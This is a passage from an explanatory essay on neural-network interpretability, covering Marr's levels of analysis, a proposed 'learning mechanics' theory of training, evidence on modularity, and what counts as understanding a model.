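Mechanists argue that researchers can work at more than one level, because a part at one level is usually a mechanism at the level below. A register, for example, is one part of a processor and also an arrangement of many transistors. Much of the dispute between top-down and bottom-up research rests on the assumption that researchers must choose one level. Herbert Simon notes that scientists regularly treat very complex things as elementary, as some kinds of astronomy treat whole stars. Near-decomposability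 helps explain why this works, since the details inside a star have little effect on its neighbours.

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels for anything that processes information. The network that adds modulo 113 can be described at all of them:

| Level | Question | Answer for this network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computational | What problem does it solve? | Adding two numbers modulo 113 |
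| Algorithmic | What representations and steps does it use? | It turns numbers into angles on several circles and adds the angles |
| Implementation | What carries out the steps? | Matrix multiplications with particular weights, running on a chip |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that we already know the implementation of every network, so researchers lack good answers at the other two levels, the task and the algorithm. Work on one level can help with another. Researchers who know the task know what the algorithm has to achieve, and they can use the weights to find out which of several possible algorithms the network uses.

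Studying a model's parts can also lead to discoveries. Anthropic's researchers found Claude's 6 + 9 feature active in a journal reference, an example that someone who started with a list of arithmetic tasks would probably not have thought of.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that low-level explanations may be hard or even impossible to turn into higher-level ones. They also distinguish a model from the system that people use, which may include other software or several models working together. A group of AI agents, like a flock of birds, could behave in ways that no explanation of a single member predicts. For such a system, individual models may be the right parts to start with.

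### A physics of training

Deep learning may have useful quantities similar to the temperature and pressure that weather forecasters rely on. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Jamie Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) hope for a theory, which they call "learning mechanics", that would describe how training works mainly through averages and other coarse statistics. They agree with Hendrycks and Hiscott that the main difficulty is complexity, because nothing about training is hidden.

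One success concerns the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The best value usually gets smaller as networks get wider, and searching for it on a very large model is expensive. Theorists write the rate as

η = η₀ × widthᶜ

and work out which exponent c, together with similar exponents for other settings, allows a network to keep learning new features however wide it becomes. Engineers can then find η₀ on a small network and use it on a large one. The theory is strictly about extremely wide networks and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths. But it is useful, and it doesn't assign a role to any part of the network.

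Learning mechanics won't explain how a model gets from "Dallas" to "Austin". Simon and colleagues accept that it can't by itself answer questions about meaning. They compare it to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology, and they expect to need all three. They also liken the three to Marr's levels, but the match is loose because Marr's lowest level covers what carries out a finished computation, while learning mechanics is largely about how training produces it.

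The theory could help interpretability in two ways. It could show when the field's usual assumptions hold:

- features correspond to directions in activation space;
- features and circuits occupy particular parts of the network;
- only a few of them matter for any one input;
- complex computations are combinations of simpler ones.

It could also explain why mechanisms form, much as evolution explains why animals have the organs they do. Some of this work has begun, for example on how long induction heads take to form, but most is still planned. Simon and colleagues expect that building up to large language models will take considerable time.

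Their review is also relevant to Fodor's objection. Networks with different starting weights, designs and even kinds of data often come to represent things in similar ways, and the similarity tends to grow as models improve. If this is right, a behaviour may have fewer possible mechanisms than Fodor's examples suggest. But how similar two networks look depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity, and sparse autoencoders don't learn the same features even when trained twice on the same network.

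### What evidence could settle

How modular trained networks are is an empirical question. One way to study it, suggested by Herbert Simon's table of heat flows, is to compare how strongly components affect one another within groups and between groups. Weak connections can't simply be ignored, because their combined effect depends on whether their contributions add up or cancel out. If 10,000 connections each contribute 0.01 with random signs, the total typically has a magnitude of about 1, but if the signs are all the same, the magnitude is 100.

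The results so far are mixed. Small sets of neurons can control some narrow choices, but preserving a large model's predictions in general takes far more neurons, and removing supposedly unneeded pieces of the weights all at once can severely damage the model. Training also matters, since OpenAI got much smaller circuits by forcing most weights to zero. It therefore makes little sense to call neural networks in general decomposable or not.

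Researchers can also measure how often an explanation based on parts predicts a rare failure, and whether a top-down explanation does better on the same cases. Few studies have made that comparison directly, though we would learn more from it than from further analogies with the weather.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for concepts that matter to a model's behaviour but that no person could understand. They argue that interpretability can succeed only if such concepts are rare or unimportant, but they offer no proof that they are. It is hard to say how evidence could settle whether models use alien concepts. Each concept that researchers explain is weak evidence that alien concepts are rare or unimportant. A failure to explain a concept is ambiguous, because the concept may be alien or researchers may not have found the right words yet.

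People also disagree about what counts as understanding. Jonas and Kording mention two possible standards: being able to fix a system when it breaks, and describing a part so accurately that an artificial one could replace it. Neither is quite satisfactory for networks. Fine-tuning can correct a model's behaviour without anyone understanding the fault, and a transcoder can replace a layer fairly well on familiar text before anyone has looked at any of its features. Both are useful, but most people would want an explanation to include something a person can follow.

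Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that people can interpret a network only at some chosen level of precision, and that the choice reflects what they want to do with the result. A rough account may be enough to steer a model's tone, but guaranteeing that a model is safe in a critical system requires a far more precise one, because a mechanism that the rough account leaves out could cause harm.
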